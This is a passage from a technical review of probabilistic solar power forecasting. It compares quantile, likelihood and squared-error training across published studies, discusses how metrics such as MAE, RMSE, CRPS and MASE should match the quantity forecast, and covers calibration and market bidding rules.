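Estimating the mean from unevenly spaced quantile levels, such as the common set of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, requires a weighted average. In the noon hour, the plain average of these five quantiles is 57.6 MW. Weighting each quantile by the share of probability closest to its level gives 59 MW, which is still 4 MW too low because five levels are too few to locate the jump.

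A larger problem is that no finite set of levels includes the ends of the distribution. Suppose a clear sky would again give 80 MW, but a storm has a 4% chance of cutting output to 5 MW. The mean is 77 MW. All ten quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95 are 80 MW because the storm affects only the lowest 4% of the distribution, so their average is 80 MW, 3 MW above the mean.

The average of n quantiles, taken at the midpoints of n equal probability intervals, differs from the mean by at most the range of possible outputs divided by 2n. For outputs between 0 and 80 MW, that is 4 MW with ten quantiles and 0.8 MW with 51. This error raises one plant's RMSE only slightly, from 14.7 to 15.0 MW in the storm example. But it has the same sign wherever the sky is likely to be clear, so it adds up across plants. The combined forecast for a hundred such plants would be 300 MW too high.

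A Bernstein network avoids this problem because each polynomial in its formula has an area of 1/(n + 1). The mean of its distribution is therefore the average of its coefficients, which is 54.7 MW in the example with 24, 60 and 80 MW. The formula includes the tails, although it extrapolates them from levels where the network had more data.

### Seven plants in Hungary

*Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (Mayer, Baran and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of these methods on solar power. It uses output readings taken every 15 minutes at seven Hungarian plants, five of about 500 kW and two of about 19 MW. The researchers started with the European weather centre's ensemble of 51 simulations and used a chain of physical models to convert each simulation's irradiance, temperature and wind into a power forecast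 for the next day. They then trained seven methods to correct the 51 power forecasts, a step called post-processing.

Three methods fitted a censored normal distribution. The simplest used regression to set the centre and spread from the ensemble, the second added boosting to select the inputs, and the third used a neural network. The other four predicted quantiles, using a linear quantile regression, a plain quantile network with 51 outputs, a Bernstein network and a non-crossing network. The researchers trained all seven separately for each plant on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested them on data from 2023.

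They judged the median by MAE and the mean by RMSE, which is the consistent pairing. The scores below are averages over the plants, as percentages of mean daytime output:

| Method | CRPS | MAE of median | RMSE of mean | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ensemble | 21.33 | 27.58 | 44.07 | 9.79 |
| Censored normal, regression | 18.95 | 26.46 | 42.41 | 5.19 |
| Censored normal, boosted | 18.96 | 26.22 | 42.20 | 4.16 |
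| Censored normal, neural network | 18.58 | 26.00 | 42.14 | 3.48 |
| Linear quantile regression | 18.65 | 26.39 | 42.03 | 2.12 |
| Quantile network | 18.18 | 25.84 | 41.86 | 1.68 |
| Bernstein network | 18.19 | 25.78 | 41.91 | 2.07 |
| Non-crossing network | 18.20 | 25.78 | 41.91 | 1.65 |

Every method lowered the CRPS of the uncorrected ensemble, by 11.1 to 14.7%. The point forecasts improved less, by at most 6.5% in MAE and 5.0% in RMSE. About half of the quantile network's reduction in RMSE came from removing the bias. Subtracting a constant 9.79 from the uncorrected forecasts would have lowered their RMSE from 44.07 to about 43.0.

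The quantile network's MAE was 2.3% lower than the censored-normal regression's, and its RMSE was 1.3% lower. Part of that lead comes from using a neural network, since the quantile network's lead over the censored-normal network was 0.6% in MAE and 0.7% in RMSE. Its 2.2% lead in CRPS is better established, because the three quantile networks beat the other four methods on CRPS by statistically significant margins. For most of the day, the censored-normal network's MAE was within the quantile network's margin of uncertainty.

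The results show that one quantile-trained network can produce forecasts suited to both MAE and RMSE. None of the methods was a point forecaster trained on MSE, so the results do not show whether a network trained that way would have had an RMSE below 41.86%. Mayer and colleagues also did not report the RMSE of the medians, so it is unclear how much taking the mean lowered RMSE.

The constraints against crossing made almost no difference. The plain quantile network had the lowest CRPS of the three, by a hundredth of a point. The researchers' CRPS formula treats the 51 quantiles as an unordered set, which has the same effect as sorting them, so crossing could not harm the plain network's score. The researchers had four full years of training data for each plant, and they expect constraints to help more when data are scarce.

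### Quantile loss against squared error

Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep and Probabilistic Solar Irradiance Forecast at the Arctic Circle*, included a network trained on MSE. They used an LSTM to forecast irradiance at a station in southern Norway for each of the next 36 hours, keeping the design and changing the output and the loss. One version predicted quantiles, and four fitted a distribution by likelihood. Two of those four used Johnson's distributions, which are skewed transformations of the normal distribution. The SU type has no limits, and the SB type stays between a minimum and a maximum.

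The last column is the average gap between the stated and the observed coverage of the forecast intervals, in percentage points.

| Output | MAE (W/m²) | RMSE (W/m²) | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast, trained on MSE | 52.9 | 77.5 | – |
| Quantiles | 53.1 | 80.5 | 6.5 |
| Normal distribution | 52.8 | 79.9 | 14.6 |
| Johnson's SU | 52.5 | 79.9 | 12.1 |
| Johnson's SB | 49.0 | 79.3 | 30.9 |
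| Weibull distribution | 56.0 | 88.2 | 33.6 |

The MSE-trained network had the lowest RMSE, 3.7% below the quantile version's. Theory predicts this if the quantile version's point forecast was its median, but Erdmann and colleagues do not state which number they used. In that case, the quantile version should also have had a lower MAE than the MSE-trained network, but its MAE was 0.4% higher, a gap small enough that it could easily be noise. The researchers also chose settings such as the learning rate for the MSE-trained network and reused them for the others, which gave the MSE-trained network an advantage.

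Johnson's SB had by far the lowest MAE and the second-worst coverage. The researchers suspect that its fixed limits help the point forecast and harm the tails. Night hours may also explain some of the poor coverage. An SB distribution gives no probability to exactly zero, so a reading of zero at night falls below every interval, even when the error is tiny.

The Porto results allow a simpler comparison because the same program produced both forecasts. Khan and colleagues' ordinary LightGBM model had an nRMSE of 11.79% of capacity and an nMAE of 8.29%. The median from their quantile LightGBM had an nRMSE of 11.89%. They did not list its MAE, but MAE is twice the pinball loss at level 0.5, which was 0.64 kW, so the MAE was 1.28 kW, or about 7.8% of the plant's 16.32 kW capacity. The median's RMSE was therefore 0.8% higher than the ordinary model's, and its MAE was about 5% lower. LightGBM minimises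 squared error by default, so both differences are in the expected direction, though they come from one plant and one test year.

### Quantile loss against likelihood in 259 regions

Smyl and colleagues tested their any-quantile network on hourly PV output for 259 European regions. The data cover 1986 to 2015 and come from satellite estimates of sunlight, not from meters. The models forecast the next 48 hours from past output alone. The researchers trained the final models on data up to 2013, tested them on 2013 to 2015, and left out hours with no output.

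Among the rival neural networks, DeepAR (a recurrent network) and a standard transformer fitted a Student's t-distribution by maximum likelihood, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) trained on the summed pinball loss at a fixed set of quantile levels. ARIMA, a classical statistical model, was a simple baseline. All scores below are percentages of capacity, except the calibration error, which is the average gap in percentage points between each quantile's level and how often output fell below that quantile.

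| Model | Training loss | CRPS | Calibration error | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-quantile network | Pinball | 6.2 | 1.5 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| TFT | Pinball | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10.1 | 14.6 |
| ARIMA | Statistical fit | 7.3 | 2.7 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| DeepAR | Likelihood | 7.7 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| Transformer | Likelihood | 9.7 | 19.6 | 12.9 | 18.9 |

The two networks trained on pinball loss were the best on every score except calibration, where ARIMA was slightly ahead of TFT. Both networks trained on likelihood did worse than ARIMA. This may be due more to the assumed Student's t-distribution than to training on likelihood, because the distribution is symmetric and unbounded, which suits solar output poorly. Differences in the networks' designs may also have contributed.

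The any-quantile network's lead depends heavily on its design, which combines the three most confident of four networks for each forecast. Removing this mechanism raised CRPS from 6.1% for an average of five complete models to 9.0%, which is worse than ARIMA. Training on pinball loss was therefore not enough to make the network accurate.

Smyl and colleagues calculated both MAE and MSE from the median. The values in the RMSE column, which are square roots of the average MSE, are therefore probably higher than these models could achieve. The any-quantile network could have produced a mean without extra training, by taking a suitably weighted average of the 99 quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99 and the two beyond them.

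### A deterministic model with the lowest RMSE

In the Swiss comparison of forecasts up to two hours ahead, IrradianceNet, the only neural network that made point forecasts, had the lowest RMSE. Lanzilao and Meyer compared it with models that produce an ensemble of ten possible futures, including SHADECast, a generative neural network, and SolarSTEPS, which simulates how the clouds seen in satellite images move and change. The researchers calculated RMSE for the ensembles from the ensemble mean, because the mean minimizes expected squared error.

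IrradianceNet's RMSE was on average 10.5% lower than that of the satellite-based ensembles for irradiance, and 6.1% lower than SHADECast's for power. The small size of the ensembles accounts for some of these gaps. The mean of m random draws from a perfect predictive distribution with variance σ² varies around the true mean with variance σ²/m, so its expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/m). With ten members, RMSE is about 5% higher than it would be for the exact mean. That could explain most of the gap for power but less than half for irradiance.

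SHADECast had the lowest CRPS for irradiance, 17.7% below IrradianceNet's MAE. The two scores are directly comparable, but a probabilistic forecast scores better by stating its uncertainty, even if its median is no more accurate. In the noon hour, a forecast with the exact probabilities has an expected CRPS of 11.8 MW, 30% below the 16.8 MW MAE of its median. In Hungary, the quantile network's CRPS was also 30% below the MAE of its median. SHADECast's lead therefore does not mean that its median was closer to the actual irradiance than IrradianceNet's forecast.

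### Checking the calibration

A low CRPS or MAE does not guarantee that the stated probabilities are right. Users who plan reserves from a 5% quantile need output to fall below it about 5% of the time.

The Hungarian ensemble was overconfident before correction. The range of its 51 simulations should have contained the actual output about 96% of the time, but this coverage did not rise much above 67% at any time of day. After post-processing, all seven methods had coverage close to 96% from 08:00 to 14:00 UTC, and the best quantile methods kept it for nearly the whole day. The part of CRPS that comes from poor calibration fell from 7.63 points to between 1.5 and 2.0 for the censored-normal methods, and to between 0.4 and 0.8 for the quantile methods.

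In forecasts for one week in April, the censored-normal methods gave narrow intervals on mornings when the sky was likely to be clear, while the quantile methods gave intervals that extended much further down, leaving some probability for unexpected cloud. The recorded clear-sky index also has this lower tail in mostly clear hours.

The correction widened the intervals, but at the same observed coverage the corrected intervals were narrower than the original ones, so the uncorrected ensemble had only looked more precise.

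An interval's coverage can also be correct when its quantiles are wrong. If output falls below the forecast's 0.1 quantile 5% of the time and below its 0.9 quantile 85% of the time, the interval between them still covers 80% of outcomes. Both quantiles are too low, and the median and mean probably are too. Mayer and colleagues therefore also checked each quantile separately with a reliability diagram, which plots how often output was below each quantile against the quantile's level.

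Intervals from small ensembles need a lower coverage target. If all members are equally plausible, an ensemble of m members encloses the outcome with probability (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 82% for ten members. The 90% intervals that Lanzilao and Meyer took from ten members therefore could not reach 90% coverage even with perfect forecasts. For irradiance, coverage was 70% with SHADECast and 60% with SolarSTEPS, so both were overconfident, but by less than the comparison with 90% suggests.

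Khan and colleagues widened their overconfident Porto intervals using conformal calibration. They set aside six months of data and measured how far each hour's output was outside its forecast interval, counting the distance as negative if the output was inside. About 80% of these distances were at most 0.32 kW, so they moved both ends of every interval outwards by that amount. The average width grew from 3.45 to 4.07 kW.

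The method guarantees the intended coverage on average if the hours set aside are statistically interchangeable with future ones, but weather meets this condition only roughly. It also widens every interval by the same amount, whether the day is clear or overcast. During one cloudy spell in May 2016, the median was still well above the actual output on the darkest days. The correction moves both ends of the interval outwards but does not change the median, so it improved the intervals without changing the MAE or RMSE of the point forecast.

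## Judging a model by a metric it was not trained on

Mayer and colleagues scored each method's median by MAE and its mean by RMSE. Most solar studies instead forecast one value per hour and score it with several metrics, although a different value would usually do better on at least one of them.

### What ten solar studies report

*Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Methods for Irradiance Nowcasting with Sky Images* (Varaschin and Silva, 2025) compares ten networks, all trained on the squared error of the clear-sky index, with settings chosen by the same loss. Across the three sites combined, the best three networks rank in the same order on RMSE and MAE, but the order below them changes. ResNet34 rises from seventh by RMSE to fourth by MAE, while MobileNetV2 falls from fifth to eighth.

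All ten networks were trained with the same loss, so the loss cannot explain this. Unstable training is a likelier cause. Under clear skies in California, ResNet34 had an RMSE of 31.65 W/m² with a standard deviation of 24.91, while ResNet50, the best network overall, had an RMSE of 12.89 W/m² with a standard deviation of 0.39. A run with very large errors in some hours raises RMSE much more than MAE.

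Sheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *R²Energy*, compared 16 models on 539 solar stations in three Chinese provinces, at 1, 24 and 72 hours ahead. Their training equation contains a general loss ℓ that they do not specify. The same model has the lowest MAE and the lowest RMSE in seven of the nine solar tests. Both exceptions are at 72 hours. In Anhui, a recurrent network called GRU has an MAE 1.8% below that of DLinear, a simple linear model, while DLinear's RMSE is 1.4% lower. Both gaps are smaller than the spread between runs. (This leaves out a third model, Informer, whose 72-hour MAE in Anhui repeats its one-hour figure and is probably a copying error.)

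Every model used a reconstruction of the actual weather instead of a weather forecast. This removes one source of uncertainty, so the gap between mean and median is probably smaller than it would be in daily operation.

Kaur, Islam and Mahmud (2022), in *A Bayesian Deep Learning Technique with an Advanced Divergence Scheme*, forecast the output of a rooftop solar system in Australia one day ahead. Their networks' weights are probability distributions, so each forecast is also a distribution. The researchers drew samples from it and calculated both RMSE and MAE from the samples' mean. The median of the same samples would have suited MAE better. Kaur, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *A VAE-Bayesian Deep Learning Scheme for Solar Generation Forecasting*, also use the predictive mean as their forecast, but they evaluate it with RMSE and evaluate the distribution with pinball loss.

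The table adds six studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Training loss | Point forecast scored | Metrics | Effect of the metric on the order of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, 2026 | Not named | Not named | MAE, RMSE, qualification rate | Best model differs in two of nine solar tests |
| Khan and colleagues, 2026 | Differs by model | Differs by model | RMSE, MAE | Neural network first on RMSE, support vector regression on MAE |
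| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Absolute error | Close to the median | MAE, RMSE | A squared-error combination is ahead on RMSE, behind on MAE |
| Smyl and colleagues, 2026 | Pinball or likelihood | Median | CRPS, MAE, MSE, calibration | Same order except on calibration |
| Mayer and colleagues, 2025 | CRPS or pinball | Median for MAE, mean for RMSE | CRPS, MAE, RMSE | Linear quantile regression fourth of seven on RMSE, sixth on MAE |
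| Varaschin and Silva, 2025 | Squared error | Close to the mean | RMSE, MAE | Changes below third place |
| Erdmann and colleagues, 2024 | Squared error, pinball or likelihood | Not named for the probabilistic versions | MAE, RMSE, coverage | Squared-error network first on RMSE, Johnson's SB on MAE |
| Grzebyk and colleagues, 2023 | Squared error | Close to the mean | MAE, RMSE, MAPE | Persistence last on MAE, first on MAPE |
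| Kaur and colleagues, 2022 | Bayesian likelihood | Mean | RMSE, MAE, pinball, Winkler score | Two networks swap places on pinball loss |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2021 | Bayesian likelihood | Mean | RMSE, pinball | Proposed network first on both |

In eight of the ten papers, the ranking of the models depends on the metric, though the differences between models are often smaller than the noise. Only Mayer and colleagues change the point forecast to suit the metric. The papers are not a random sample of the field.

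In the 2022 Australian study by Kaur and colleagues, a bidirectional network (BiLSTM) beat a plain LSTM by 3.6% on RMSE and 9% on MAE, but its average pinball loss was 4% higher. This reversal has little to do with means and medians. A point forecast's pinball loss, averaged over quantile levels spread evenly around 0.5, is half its MAE, so the BiLSTM would have scored about 0.024 kWh if it had issued its mean as every quantile. Its reported pinball loss was 0.281 kWh, more than eleven times as much. Either its predictive distributions were far too wide or the MAE and pinball loss figures are on different scales.

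### Reasons to accept a mismatch

Some metrics are hard to train on, as Grzebyk and colleagues found with the absolute percentage loss. The qualification rate in *R²Energy*, which is an industry standard in China, is even harder to train on. It is the share of forecasts whose error stays within a fixed limit. A tiny change to a forecast almost never moves its error across that limit, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and can't guide training.

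(The limit appears to be 25% of capacity, although the printed formula allows 75%. The physical baseline in Anhui had an RMSE of 17% of capacity one hour ahead, so at most about 5% of its errors could have exceeded 75%. Its reported rate was 86%.)

One forecast may also have to serve several customers. A grid operator who adds up forecasts for many plants needs means, while a plant owner whose contract specifies MAE needs a median. A company that sells both of them the same number can't meet both needs unless the mean and median are equal.

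The choice of loss hardly matters when the distribution is nearly symmetric, because its mean and median are then close. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested this in *Foundation or Formula* with TimesFM-3, a general-purpose forecasting model that Google released in August 2026. On nine kinds of simulated series, they replaced the model's median forecast with the average of its nine deciles, which approximates the mean. A scaled version of MAE changed by at most 0.01 on seven of them. Solar output is more skewed than most of these series, but even at Chilbolton the choice of loss changed RMSE by less than 4%.

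The best argument for training with one loss and judging by a different metric is that the loss is only a tool. A developer who tries several losses and keeps the one with the lowest RMSE on validation data is still optimizing for RMSE. If that loss is pinball loss, as it was for rainfall over the Netherlands, there is no theoretical reason to reject it. Forecasting the exact conditional mean would have given an even lower RMSE, but a model may not be able to learn it from finite data.

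This argument requires the developer to run the contest. Many papers use a default loss and add the other metrics at the end.

### When the loss gets the credit

Suppose two teams know the exact probabilities for the noon hour with fog. One trains its network on squared error and forecasts 63.2 MW, and the other trains on absolute error and forecasts 80 MW. The second team's MAE is 29% lower, and the first team's RMSE is 16% lower. Both differences come from the training loss, but if either team's network also has a new design, the team could easily credit its lower error to the design.

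The effect of changing the loss is smaller in real experiments, but so are the margins between models. Switching the loss lowered MAE by 2 to 8% in the controlled solar experiments, while ResNet50's MAE in the sky-image benchmark is 1.9% below the runner-up's. That lead is credible partly because both networks were trained with the same loss. If the runner-up alone had been trained on absolute error, it might well have had the lowest MAE.

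Comparing MAE and RMSE helps to show whether a model's gain comes only from predicting the median instead of the mean. When forecasts are close to ideal, that change lowers MAE and raises RMSE, so a large improvement in both must have another cause. *Photovoltaic power forecasting using quantum machine learning* (Sagingalieva, Komornyik and colleagues, 2023) reports that an LSTM containing quantum circuits cut both MAE and MSE by more than 40% relative to the strongest rival. Predicting the median instead of the mean can't explain that result, although better tuning could.

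The second model, which forecasts over any horizon, has an MAE 16% below the best rival's. A gain in MAE alone is more ambiguous. Comparing the quantum model with its classical counterpart helps, because the two have the same recurrent layers and differ only in the output layer. If they were also trained with the same loss, the loss cannot explain the gap between them.

When retraining every rival model is impractical, an evaluator can adjust their existing forecasts to suit the metric. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (Uniejewski and Ziel, 2025) gives a simple way to turn point forecasts into quantiles. For each hour of the day, the method takes the errors from roughly the past year and adds their τ quantile to the new forecast. With τ = 0.5, this turns a forecast of the mean into an approximate forecast of the median. For example, if a model forecasts 63.2 MW at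 noon every day and is 16.8 MW too low on 70% of days, the median error is 16.8 MW and the corrected forecast is 80 MW.

The correction is the same on clear and cloudy days, so it would not reproduce a median that depends on the weather, but it shows roughly how much of a model's advantage in MAE comes from its training loss.

### Pairing each metric with a quantity

Gneiting argues that it is not meaningful to ask for a forecast without naming the quantity to predict, such as the mean or median, and then score it with an arbitrary metric. The best forecast is then undefined, and two forecasters with identical beliefs can get very different scores. In his simulation, the statistician who always reports the true mean ranks first only on squared error. She would also rank first on absolute, percentage and relative error if she reported the number that minimizes the expected value of each.

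Common practice does not follow this rule. Gneiting counted the metrics in the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of the 208 papers that compared forecasts by an average score, 85% used squared error, 25% absolute error and 8% percentage error. Some used more than one.

Stephan Kolassa, who studies demand forecasting, makes the same case for sales of slow-moving goods, where the median can be zero while the mean is not. The remedy is to state the quantity first and then choose the metric:

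| Quantity the forecaster states | Matching loss | Metrics suitable for ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Squared error | RMSE, MSE, skill based on RMSE |
| Median | Absolute error, or pinball at 0.5 | MAE, MAE ÷ capacity, weighted MAPE |
| Quantile at level τ | Pinball at τ | Pinball at τ |
| Whole distribution | Pinball at many levels, or CRPS | CRPS |

A study can still report MAE for a mean forecast as long as it does not rank models by it. A probabilistic forecaster can follow Mayer and colleagues and take a different point forecast from the distribution for each metric. This does not weaken the test of the distribution, because Gneiting proves that taking a quantity from a predictive distribution and scoring it with a metric consistent for that quantity gives a proper score, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by misreporting their probabilities.

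Naming the median does not force anyone to use MAE. Gneiting's general result for quantiles gives, at level 0.5, the family

½ × |g(F) − g(O)|,

where F is the forecast, O is the output and g is any function that never decreases. Choosing the logarithm for g gives a relative error, half of |ln(F/O)|, whose expected value is lowest at the median. In the noon hour, leaving out the factor of one half, a forecast of 80 MW has an expected score of 0.36 and a forecast of 24 MW has 0.84. MAPE ranks the two the other way round. The logarithmic error would therefore suit someone who wants relative errors without MAPE's bias towards low forecasts, although it has no finite value when output is zero.

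Some quantities have no matching metric. Gneiting notes that no metric is strictly consistent for the conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. Someone planning for very dark days might naturally want this figure, but they would have to evaluate the lower tail of the distribution instead.

### The case for several metrics

A metric that matches the training loss can miss differences that matter to a user. Varaschin and Silva compared photographs with long and short exposures, because short exposures show the area around the sun in more detail. In Colorado, short exposures left RMSE almost unchanged (62.16 W/m² against 62.10) but lowered MAE by 3.3%. More than half of the gain came from clear skies, where MAE fell by 19%, compared with 1.5% under cloud. Clear-sky photographs made up 36% of the test set but only about 10% of the absolute error and 1%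 of the squared error. RMSE matches the networks' loss, and a reader who saw only that metric would have concluded that exposure made no difference in Colorado.

Sheng and colleagues found that the day-ahead MAE of a GRU network in Anhui was 6.8% of capacity during both heatwaves and rainstorms. This was 48% lower than the MAE of a simple physical formula in heatwaves, but only 1% lower in rainstorms. Errors in a rainstorm are small partly because the panels produce little power, so MAE alone makes the network look equally useful in both kinds of weather.

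Some users need a forecast of the range of possible values rather than a mean or a median. Uniejewski and Ziel give an example from the German electricity market, where the price depends on residual load, the demand left after wind and solar. If residual load is exactly 30 GW, the price in their example is €92 per MWh. If 30 GW is only the centre of a range of possible values, the expected price is about €122, because prices rise steeply when supply is short. A trader who put even a perfect forecast of the mean into the price curve would therefore underestimate the expected price. Adding quantile forecasts of demand, wind and solar to Uniejewski and Ziel's price models lowered RMSE by up to 13%, and the extreme quantiles were the most influential inputs.

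Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) write in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that "no single metric captures all dimensions of forecast quality". They suggest reporting CRPS or pinball loss and a check on calibration. For models that simulate whole sequences of future values, they add a score for how realistically the values change from hour to hour. A model can predict the right range for every hour and still be wrong about how long cloud will last, which matters when sizing a battery.

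Reporting several metrics is useful for describing a forecast but not for ranking models. If two metrics disagree about which model is better, a third does not resolve the disagreement. Some metrics are also redundant. Sagingalieva and colleagues list MAE, MSE, RMSE, MAPE, R² and variance accounted for (VAF). On any single test set, MSE, RMSE and R² always rank models in the same order, so agreement among them is not extra evidence. It is sensible to choose one matched metric in advance to decide the winner, and to use others to show where the winner is weak.

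### General time-series models and MASE

The same problem arises with general time-series models, which train on huge collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that some of these models predict the mean and others the median, depending on the training loss. A user who averages the forecasts of one model of each kind gets neither the mean nor the median.

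A common metric for these models is the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = MAE of the forecast ÷ MAE of a naive forecast on past data.

MASE divides a forecast's mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the training data. The naive forecast repeats the last value or, for seasonal data, the value one season earlier. Because the divisor is fixed for each series, the median still gives the lowest expected score. RMSSE uses squared errors and takes a square root, so the mean scores best instead.

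Ebrahim and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their 7,200 simulated series include one kind that imitates sales of a rarely bought product, with zero sales in about 70% of periods. The ranges below cover four lengths of history:

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of deciles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
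| Mean of past sales | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |

TimesFM-3 beat six methods designed for such products on MASE at every length, but a forecast of zero beat TimesFM-3, and the specialised methods did better on RMSSE. When the researchers used the mean of TimesFM-3's deciles as its forecast, it matched the best specialised method on RMSSE, and its large downward bias almost vanished. Four other general models behaved in much the same way, so the apparent lead on MASE came from forecasting the median and scoring it with a metric that favours medians.

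None of the nine simulated processes resembles solar output, and the lesson applies only in part. Zeros in solar data are predictable because they come at night, so a model cannot get a low error by forecasting zero at noon. The bias would often be in the opposite direction, because at a mostly sunny site the median is above the mean, and a model chosen for its low MASE would tend to forecast too much.

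The noon hour shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose each day has the same 70% chance that the fog will clear, independent of the day before, and the naive forecast repeats yesterday's noon output. It is wrong by 56 MW on 42% of days, which gives an MAE of 23.5 MW and an RMSE of 36.3 MW. Dividing by these:

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MW (median) | **0.71** | 0.85 |
| 63.2 MW (mean) | 1.00 | **0.71** |
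| Yesterday's output | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MASE divides a forecast's mean absolute error by that of copying yesterday's output. When only two outputs are possible, forecasting the mean minimizes RMSE but has the same expected absolute error as the copy, so it scores 1. With a continuous range of outputs, the mean would usually score below 1, but the median would still score better wherever the distribution is skewed.

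The gap is likely to be widest when a general model is given only past power output, as TimesFM-3 was in these tests. Without a weather forecast, it cannot predict a day ahead whether a morning will be foggy or clear, so its forecast has to allow for both. TimesFM-3 provides the 0.1 to 0.9 quantiles, from which a solar user can estimate the mean, although they leave out the lowest and highest tenths of the distribution.

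MASE divides a model's MAE by the MAE of a simple forecast, so it also depends on which simple forecast is used. If that forecast repeats the previous day's output, a desert plant has a tiny divisor, because one clear day closely resembles the next, and such plants get a large weight in an average of MASE over many sites. If it repeats the previous hour's output, the divisor is large even without cloud, because output rises and falls with the sun. For a plant that climbs to 80 MW and returns to zero on a clear day, the hourly changes add up to 160 MW, or an average of 6.7 MW per hour over 24 hours. A model could then have a MASE well below 1 just by predicting this daily rise and fall.

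## Competitions, market revenue and grid penalties

A producer who sells solar power a day ahead commits to an amount for each hour before knowing the weather. If the panels produce more or less, the market settles the difference, called the imbalance, usually at a worse price. A 10 MW miss has the same effect on MAE and RMSE in either direction, but the market penalty often depends on the direction.

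### The bidding rule

*Feature-driven Improvement of Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading* (2019) describes the common dual-price market, in which producers receive the day-ahead price or less for surplus energy and pay the day-ahead price or more for shortfalls.

Let p be the day-ahead price. Each surplus MWh earns a euros less than p, and each missing MWh costs b euros more than p. If the producer sells x and the output is Y, then

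revenue = px + (p − a) × surplus − (p + b) × shortfall.

The amount sold, plus any surplus, minus any shortfall, always equals the output, so

revenue = pY − a × surplus − b × shortfall.

The bid does not affect the first term. The other two add up to the penalty, which is a for each MWh of output above the bid and b for each MWh below it. This penalty is the pinball loss at level a/(a + b), multiplied by a + b. The bid with the highest expected revenue is therefore the quantile of output at level a/(a + b), and a model trained on pinball loss at that level predicts this bid directly.

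Suppose a is €10 and b is €30, so the level is 0.25. In the noon hour, with a 30% chance of 24 MW in fog and a 70% chance of 80 MW in sun, the 0.25 quantile is 24 MW. The expected penalties are:

- bid 24 MW: 0.7 × 56 × 10 = €392
- bid the mean, 63.2 MW: 0.7 × 16.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 39.2 × 30 = €470.40
- bid the median, 80 MW: 0.3 × 56 × 30 = €504

The bid with the lowest penalty has by far the highest MAE and RMSE of the three. It is also sensitive to prices. If b falls to €20, the level rises to 0.33 and the best bid jumps to 80 MW.

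The differences are smaller as a share of revenue, because most of a producer's income depends on the sun and the price rather than on the forecast. At a day-ahead price of €60, expected revenue is €3,400 with the best of these bids and €3,288 with the worst, a gap of 3%.

If a and b are equal, the level is 0.5 and the best bid is the median. *Sizing of a PV/Battery System Through Stochastic Control and Plant Aggregation* (2019) uses this case for a solar plant with a battery. To minimise the total absolute imbalance, the plant offers the median for each hour of the next day, then corrects it in the intraday market using a newer median.

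The same reasoning applies to a grid operator deciding how much reserve to buy. Another megawatt of reserve has a definite cost, and it prevents a blackout only if demand net of local wind and solar exceeds what the operator has covered. The operator should keep buying until the probability of a shortage equals the cost of reserve divided by the value of lost load, which is the estimated harm from each MWh that customers go without. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021) gives this ratio as 0.01 to 0.25%, or roughly one hour to one day a year. An operator therefore needs a quantile beyond the 0.01 to 0.99 range that most solar forecasting networks predict.

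### Uncertain prices and single prices

Producers do not know a and b when they bid. *Distributionally robust trading strategies for renewable energy producers* (2022) treats which penalty applies as random, because in many hours only one of them does. If the penalties are unrelated to the producer's output, the rule still works with their expected values. For example, a surplus penalty of €20 in half of the hours and a shortfall penalty of €60 in the other half have expected values of €10 and €30, which again gives a level of 0.25. The paper also derives bids for a producer who distrusts the output forecast or the estimated chance of each penalty, and tests them on French wind power.

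Grid penalties are often correlated with solar output. Fog over one plant usually covers its neighbours too, so the whole region is short of power and missing energy becomes expensive just when this plant falls short. Suppose the shortfall penalty b averages €20 but is €40 on foggy days. Using the average leads to a bid of 80 MW, but the true expected penalty of that bid is 0.3 × 56 × 40 = €672, compared with €392 for a bid of 24 MW.

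The quantile rule fails where the market settles surplus and shortfall at one price, as Great Britain's does. With an imbalance price s, revenue is px + s(Y − x), or sY + (p − s)x, which is linear in x. The best bid is therefore as much as possible if s is expected to be below p, and nothing if it is expected to be above. *Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (2017) expresses this choice as a critical probability that the system will be short. If s is €100 when the system is short and €40 when it is long, and p is €60, the critical probability is one third. Below it, a producer who cares only about expected revenue sells the plant's full capacity, even when the forecast output is low.

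A real producer would not do this, because the losses could be very large and a large imbalance moves the price against whoever causes it. The main forecasting competition to measure revenue included this price effect in its rules.

### Two forecasting competitions

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 made pinball loss a familiar score in the field. It had separate tracks for electricity demand, prices, wind and solar, and attracted 581 participants from 61 countries (Hong, Pinson et al., 2016, *Probabilistic energy forecasting*). For each period, participants submitted 99 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99 (*Global energy forecasting competitions*, an organiser's announcement on R-bloggers). The organisers ranked entries by pinball loss and did not assess how much revenue the forecasts would have earned.

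*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that scored forecasts by pinball loss and also had teams trade in an electricity market. Each morning from February to May 2024, teams forecast the next day's combined output of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm (1.2 GW) and all the solar panels in the east of England (about 2.4 GW). For every half-hour, they submitted nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and one market bid. Sixty-six teams took part and 24 finished.

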